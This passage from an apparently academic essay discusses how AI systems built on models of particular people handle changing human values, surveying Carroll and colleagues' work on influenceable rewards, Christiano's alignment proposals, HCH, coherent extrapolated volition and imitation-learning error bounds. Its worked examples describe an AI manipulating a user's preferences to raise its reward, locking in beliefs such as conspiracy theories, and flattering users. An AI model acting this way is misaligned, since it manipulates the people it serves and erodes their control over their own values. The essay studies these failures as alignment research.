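Suppose the manager drops the degree rule. This could have happened in four ways. The manager may have read the firm's files and seen that degrees didn't predict who did well. Or the manager may have matured over ten years and stopped fearing blame for an unusual hire. A company that sells skills tests may have persuaded the manager with invented success stories. Or the manager may have early dementia, no longer remember what the rule was for, and approve whichever file is on top.

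If the twin's job is to predict the manager's next ruling, it should follow all four changes. If it ignored the invented stories, it would be wrong about what the manager will do. A delegate should instead act on what the manager has learned, but not on the stories if it can find out that they are false.

Whether a change of view should count depends less on how fast it happened or where it came from than on whether the person would keep the new view after learning how they came to hold it. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that values can change gradually or abruptly, and through outside forces or from within. Neither distinction settles whether the change should count. The manager's two colleagues, for example, were a welcome outside influence. The manager who read the files would keep the new view, but the one who believed the test company probably wouldn't.

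Maturing is harder to judge because there may be no single reason to examine. Parfit's nobleman calls his later self corrupted, and at 50 he might call his earlier self naive. Asking either self gives only its opinion of the other. When both are of sound mind, the later self at least has to live with the decision, which is a reason to let them make it. A person in cognitive decline may no longer be able to apply the test, and Dworkin and Dresser disagree about whether to follow that person's earlier or present wishes.

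A person can also act against values they still hold. Pettigrew imagines Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill is probably yielding to temptation and his values haven't changed. He also imagines Brenda, who converts after standing for days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, is fatally hurt on the way home and asks for a priest too, but whose values really have changed. The two requests are identical, so a twin that learns only from choices couldn't tell them apart. Even if Pettigrew is right about Bill, few people would want a twin to turn the priest away. Bill is there and asking, and others have reason to honor his request whether or not it fits the rest of his life.

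The test of whether someone would keep a view can fail because thorough manipulation can also change what people approve of. They may not notice the change, as with the slanted writing assistants described earlier.

### AI systems that can change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They begin with Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and order a takeaway. This resembles the cigarette promise, but an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up content with her diet and approve of what the assistant did, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

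The usual mathematical model of such a system has a set of situations s, a set of actions a, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. The system looks for the behaviour with the highest total reward. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same person can score the same action differently at different times. The system's actions can also change θ. Someone therefore has to decide which θ to use when scoring those actions.

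In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing, which scores 0. Bob would score the first showing at −100, but it would make him a believer, and he would then score each further showing at +100. Suppose there are ten steps. If the system scores each step using Bob's view at the time, showing him the theories every time totals −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so the system converts him. It would do so whenever there were more than two steps. If it uses his original view for all ten steps, the same behaviour totals −1,000, so it leaves him alone. If it uses his final view, the total is +1,000, and converting him would be worthwhile even with a single step.

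Using the original view does not solve the problem if Bob is already a believer on the first day. The system would then keep him a believer and pull him back if he began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The original view can even justify pushing someone away from it. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and a system that followed that ambition would push him into that life and keep him there, although he would come to hate it.

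They compare eight objectives in total.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system gains by making them easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any influence is fine if they end up approving |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Lock-in, or misery in pursuit of an old goal |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | No help to develop better than that, and Derek still becomes a poet |
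| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Quick influence such as clickbait, and no long-term planning |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody must choose it, and the system may still push the person away from it |
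| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The last of these, their own proposal, allows a course of action only if no version of the person that the system could bring about would rate it worse than doing nothing. It then rules out any of the allowed courses if another of them is better for at least one version and worse for none. The proposal rules out converting Bob, but it would also rule out much useful help.

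These are small invented cases, and the comparison assumes the system knows exactly what every version of the person wants. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often real systems would fail. Carroll and colleagues also link the objectives to existing methods only loosely. For example, they suggest that the common practice of training chatbots on people's judgments of finished answers resembles the final reward, which would help explain why models flatter users.

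The parallel with twins is fairly close. An assistant trained to satisfy a frozen twin of the manager would be using the initial reward, and would have an incentive to keep the manager attached to the degree rule. Updating the twin might not help, because once people settle into the view that a system encourages, they will repeat it in the next round of questions, and the new record will confirm it.

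We can't tell from Bob's scores alone that converting him is wrong. The scores could be the same if the influence were music lessons that someone would resent at first and later love, rather than conspiracy theories. Many people would welcome that influence, particularly if the learner had hoped to acquire the taste, as Callard's student does. The designer of such a system therefore has to judge which influences are acceptable, or else accept a system that does very little. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about this, since people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

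Pettigrew's weights would avoid giving every possible self a veto, but a system that can choose which future self to create could manipulate the result. If it could raise Aneri's eventual love of police work from 18 to 50, the police job would win with only about 8% of the weight on her future self. Pettigrew's rule that more distant values get less weight offers some protection, because a self that enthusiastic would count for less. But the system could get around the rule by changing her in small steps and recalculating after each one, since each new self would be close to the one before. To prevent this, someone would have to keep a record of what Aneri valued before the system began and show it to her from time to time.

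## Models of particular people in plans for aligning AI

An AI system that acts thousands of times a day can't ask a person about each action. The person may be asleep, too slow, or unable to follow a complicated plan well enough to judge it. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed that the system consult a model of a person instead. Most of these proposals are older than today's language models and assume a far better predictor than any existing twin. Several also require the model to give a considered judgment, which means extrapolating much further from the person's record than a model does when a firm uses it to predict what a manager would say this week.

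### A goal defined by hypothetical reflection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for specifying what is good by describing how to find out. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, turned this into a precise definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). The definition starts from a record of what one person perceived and did, and models the person as the simplest program that would reproduce that behaviour. The AI's goal is to bring about outcomes that score highly under the rule this modelled person would work out if they were in a safe simulated setting with an extremely powerful computer and as much time as they needed.

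The AI only has to make good guesses about the result of this simulation, without running it, much as a lawyer can predict how a court would rule without holding a trial. Christiano didn't think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but he believed it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

If the real person changes their mind after the record ends, the definition of this goal stays the same. But the modelled person could decide that the AI should ask people what they want when the time comes. Christiano has recommended aiming for instructions like this because they are less fragile than a full description of someone's values. The old record then has to be right about whom to ask and when, which is much easier than being right about everything those people will say.

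Christiano later named two weaknesses of the 2012 version. An AI might be unable to reason about such an abstract process, and people in such strange circumstances might reach bad conclusions. His later version relies on people who would actually live in the future the AI helps to create, each of whom passes the decision on to later people. These people can really change their minds at every step, but someone late in the chain might discover a mistake in their past and keep quiet about it, because undoing the mistake would mean that they never existed.

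### Acting as the overseer would approve

In 2014 Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. It learns from the overseer's past ratings and extrapolates both to new actions and to longer deliberation than the overseer has time for.

The agent can account for changes of mind more easily here, because it makes a new estimate for every action. If the manager drops the degree rule in 2025 and gives a few rejections low ratings, the agent's next estimates can reflect that. Christiano considers this one of the main advantages over giving an AI a fixed goal, which the AI might never correct.

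The ratings have to show how much better one action is than another. In Christiano's example, the agent thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent does it. With more informative ratings, an agent that is unsure whether its overseer has changed has a reason to check. Here are some invented ratings for an applicant without a degree, where the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the manager still holds the rule.

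| Action | Rating if the manager still holds the rule | Rating if the manager has dropped it | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| Offer a trial | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Ask the manager | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

The agent asks, but it would reject the applicant without asking if it were more than about 89% sure that the manager still held the rule. So the design deals with lag only if the agent's predictor allows for the possibility that people change, which a twin that treats its record as current does not do.

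### A person consulting copies of themselves

Approval-direction is limited by what the overseer can judge. Christiano's third proposal tries to extend that judgment without asking anyone to think for centuries. In this proposal, the manager has a machine that answers any question exactly as the manager would if they had the same machine. The manager can then split a hard question into parts and give them to copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Christiano calls this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

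Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* explains how an AI could use a powerful predictor to approximate a person's considered judgment. The system keeps a log of questions and the person's answers, and it answers a new question by predicting what would come next in the log. In 1% of cases, it also gives the person a question to work on for a few days, during which they can ask the predictor as many other questions as they like. The system then adds their answer to the log.

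If J is the predictor's way of answering questions, and R is the answer the person gives with J's help, the aim is

J = R

for every question. At that point, more reflection of this kind would leave the answers unchanged. Chess shows why this could be powerful. To find out whether White can win from some position, the person lists White's moves and asks J whether each resulting position is a win. If J is right about those positions, the person will be right about the first one, although they could never have worked through the whole game.

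The log also lets the predictor account for the person's changes of mind. The predictor has to guess the next entry in an ordered log, so training favors giving recent answers more weight where views have shifted. The person's time limits how much new evidence the log receives. If each answer takes three days, one person can supply about 120 a year, enough for only about 33 questions a day if 1% are referred to the person. A system that handles more questions would have to refer a smaller share of them, and would be slower to detect a change. Arbital mentions that similar tricks could reduce the person's workload further, but they would also reduce the fresh evidence.

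The condition J = R doesn't guarantee good answers. A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a republication of Christiano's post, points out that many different sets of answers probably satisfy it, some of them weird. Suppose the manager, asked whether the degree rule is fair, puts the same question to the machine and repeats its reply. Either "yes" or "no" would then satisfy the condition, and neither would reflect what the manager thinks. Requiring every question to break down into simpler ones would prevent such loops, but it would also rule out some useful ways of checking an answer.

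### Humanity's considered judgment

Christiano's proposals start with one person or a few, whereas *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposed starting with everyone. Under this proposal, as Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains it, a very advanced AI would do what people now alive would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it could, and had perfect self-knowledge and more self-control. The AI would act only where most people, improved in this way, would want the same thing.

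This target can be far from anyone's current judgment. *Normative extrapolated volition* gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulets but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time. An AI following Yudkowsky's proposal would not help with the revenge. Similarly, it would use the work test that the manager would choose after studying the firm's files, even though the manager has never suggested using one.

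An out-of-date record may matter less when the AI is predicting what someone would conclude after reflection. If the manager of 2024 and the manager of 2026 would both settle on the work test after enough reflection, it makes no difference which of them the AI models. If they would reach different conclusions, as the two selves of Parfit's nobleman might, someone still has to choose which version to model. Researchers could test this on a small scale by having people deliberate on the same question twice, several years apart. If their answers after deliberation changed less than their first reactions did, that would be some evidence that old records are safer for predicting considered judgment than for predicting current judgment.

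Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, suggested something closer to what developers could try with existing models. In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023), he notes that systems like ChatGPT already face questions of value, such as how to answer questions about abortion, and may later face much harder ones, such as which scientific research to pursue. He proposes having groups of people deliberate on such questions, training a language model on records of their deliberations, and having the model simulate a deliberation on each new question.

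Unlike most twins' records, records of deliberation show people hearing arguments and sometimes changing their minds. A model could learn from them how people revise their views, at least over a few hours or days. But given how the simulated citizens' panel described earlier went wrong, a test of Leike's plan would need to check how opinions changed as well as where they ended up.

| Proposal | What the system learns from | What it extrapolates to | How a later change of mind could enter |
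|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect normativity, 2012 version | One person's recorded behaviour | A very long simulated deliberation | Only if the modelled person tells the AI to ask real people |
| Approval-directed agents | Ratings of past actions | The rating after longer thought | Through new ratings |
| HCH, approximated with a log | Past questions and answers | Answers reached with the help of many copies | Through new answers in the log |
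| Coherent extrapolated volition | People now alive | What they would agree on with more knowledge and thought | Only by changing the starting point |
| Leike's simulated deliberation | Records of group discussions | Discussions of new questions | Through new discussions |

### How an imitator's errors build up

These proposals all need the model to stay accurate over many steps, but small errors can grow when an imitator's own actions determine what it faces next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. An imitator learns from situations the person got into. After a mistake, it may be in a situation the person would have avoided, where it has no examples to follow and is likely to make further mistakes.

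Let T be the number of steps, and suppose that each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let e be the imitator's average chance of departing from the person's choice in situations the person would have reached. Then

expected cost of the imitator ≤ expected cost of the person + eT²

Averaged over the T steps, the chance that the imitator makes its first mistake at a given step is at most e. After that, it can lose up to 1 on each remaining step, or at most T in total. The extra loss summed over all T steps is therefore at most T × e × T.

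A hypothetical delegate runs a recruitment campaign, from writing the advertisement to making the offer, and departs from the manager's choice 1% of the time. The table compares the bound with two simpler cases. In the first, each mistake affects only the step where it occurs. In the second, the first mistake ruins that step and every later one.

| Steps | Each mistake costs one step | First mistake ruins the rest | Bound (eT²) |
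|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 16 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 | 100 |

Doubling the campaign from 20 steps to 40 doubles the number of failures in the first case and nearly quadruples it in the second. The bound is even looser, and at 100 steps it doesn't rule out the delegate failing at every step.

The bound assumes the worst case after a mistake. If the delegate can always recover within three steps, the extra cost over 100 steps is at most about 3 (0.01 × 100 × 3). Recovery is easy after a badly worded advertisement, which can be replaced, but a rejection letter may lose the applicant for good. The bound also assumes that the person's judgment doesn't change. The manager's twin matched 80% of the manager's views when new and 67% after two years, so e would start at 0.2 and rise to 0.33. eT² exceeds T whenever T is greater than 1/e, so the bound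 would offer no reassurance beyond five steps at first, and beyond three after two years.

Ross and Bagnell propose two methods that train the imitator over several rounds of interaction, so that it learns from the person's choices in situations its own actions led to. This is another reason to keep the person involved after the record ends. However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, for a given number of practice runs, the worst-case loss grows with the square of the task's length, even if the learner can ask the expert what to do in each situation it reaches.

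HCH has a related problem, although its copies answer questions instead of acting in sequence. If an answer depends on 100 smaller ones, each with an independent 1% chance of error, all 100 will be right only 37% of the time. Copies can check one another's work. Arbital compares this to computing with unreliable parts, where the result depends on whether the checks remove more errors than they add. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, as happened with repeated queries in the study of American elections.

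### Drift during simulated reflection

A snapshot of a person might change during simulated reflection in ways the real person would not. Christiano acknowledges that someone who thinks for a very long time, or finds themselves inside a thought experiment, may come to care less about the real world or become convinced they live in a simulation. Even a perfect model of that person would reproduce the change.

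An imperfect model adds changes of its own. The Columbia twins' answers were closer to the underlying model's than to those of the people they imitated. Suppose a similar bias moves a simulated person's view 1% of the remaining distance toward the model's typical view each simulated day. After 100 days, 37% of the original difference would remain (0.99 to the power of 100), and after a year less than 3%. Nobody could check the result against the real person, who has never spent a year thinking about the question.

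Christiano's main reply is to keep the reflection short. A few hours at a desk under normal conditions is close to real life, and what someone would say afterwards is much easier to predict. Longer reflection can then come from many short steps, with people approving each increase in the system's power. HCH follows the same idea, because every copy starts again from the same person and works for only a few days, too short a time to drift far.

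That is a good reply to the worry about one mind thinking alone for centuries. It is less convincing for the system as a whole, because each copy passes on its conclusions, though not its memories. If each copy accepts the previous one's conclusion and changes it slightly, the final answer can be one the person would never have reached in a few days. The copies could guard against this by asking at each stage whether the real person would accept the change, but the answer would come from the same model.

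Optimists and pessimists also disagree about whether long reflection leads anywhere good, even for real people. Christiano thinks people only need to be able to make some progress, such as learning how to deliberate better, because they can leave the harder questions to their wiser successors. Pessimists worry that human thinking tends to diverge when no experiment or proof can correct it, as it has in politics and religion. On that view, a more accurate model would reproduce the divergence. Short consultations on practical matters largely avoid this dispute, but a goal defined by centuries of thought depends on settling it.

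### Questions the record never covered

An AI might also ask the model about things unlike anything in the person's record. Arbital describes an extreme case in which the system trains its predictor on random strings of text. Nearly all of the strings would be meaningless, so the predictor could be right about 99.999% of its training questions and wrong about every question that matters. The proposed remedy is to train the predictor on the kinds of questions the system actually asks. To do this, the system also learns to predict its own questions and draws training questions from those predictions.

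The remedy should work while the questions stay much the same. But if a new technology raises a new kind of question, the predictor will be wrong until the person has answered some questions like it, and the first few may be the most important. The contrast between the Stanford and Columbia results suggests that digital twins have the same weakness on a smaller scale.

People care about far more than their actions can reveal, so an AI has to predict most of their values from a small sample. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalization problem. De Font-Reaulx argues that such prediction is possible because values have a rational structure, in which some generate others. An AI could therefore infer some of a person's values from others, as well as from their behaviour, using Bayesian models that treat people as having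 beliefs and goals.

If the manager wants capable staff and requires degrees only as a sign of ability, a model could infer that they would welcome a better sign, although no past ruling mentions one. When the manager learns that degrees didn't predict performance, the model could also revise the rule without changing the aim. A twin that had only learned to reject applicants without degrees couldn't do this.

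The argument is weaker where people's preferences lack this structure. The gamblers in Las Vegas chose one bet and put a higher price on the other, so no consistent set of values would have predicted both answers. A model that assumes consistency may also supply reasons the person never had. Perhaps the manager just felt more comfortable with graduates. The model's answer would then be more sensible than the manager's own. It might be an acceptable estimate of the manager's considered judgment, but it would poorly predict what they would say today.

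### Whether preferences are the right target

Some critics think an AI should not follow even a perfect model of what people prefer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the common assumptions that preferences represent human values adequately, that rational people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that AI systems should align with those preferences.

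They argue that a ranking of options leaves out much of what people value and why. Two people may both rank the applicant with a degree first, one from snobbery and the other out of concern for patients' safety. Some values may also have no common scale, so that a person can neither rank two options nor call them equal. And the theory of rational choice requires preferences to be consistent but sets no standard for which ones are acceptable, so a bigot with consistent preferences counts as rational.

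Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold each AI system to standards that suit its social role, and have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. For a hiring system, the negotiators would include applicants and employees as well as the manager. The manager's twin could help represent the manager in those negotiations, but its verdict on an applicant wouldn't be final.

Agreed standards would make lag less of a problem in one way, because they are public. People can read them and see when they were last revised, whereas a change in the manager's mind may leave no trace. But standards go out of date too, and somebody has to apply them to cases that the negotiators didn't foresee. A firm might well ask a person, or a model of a person, to do that.

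The criticism counts most against the earlier proposals that turn one person's reflections into a score for an AI to maximise. An approval-directed agent doesn't need such a score for the whole future, and its overseer can disapprove of an action because it breaks a promise or treats an applicant unfairly. But the overseer's values still limit the agent, so it will discriminate if its overseer is bigoted.

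How far shared standards should replace a person's own judgment probably depends on who bears the consequences. Job applicants have a strong claim to a say in how a firm hires. But outsiders have no such claim in the case of S, the young woman in a vegetative state. The right question there is still whether she would have wanted tube feeding, which is what a model of her would be meant to predict.
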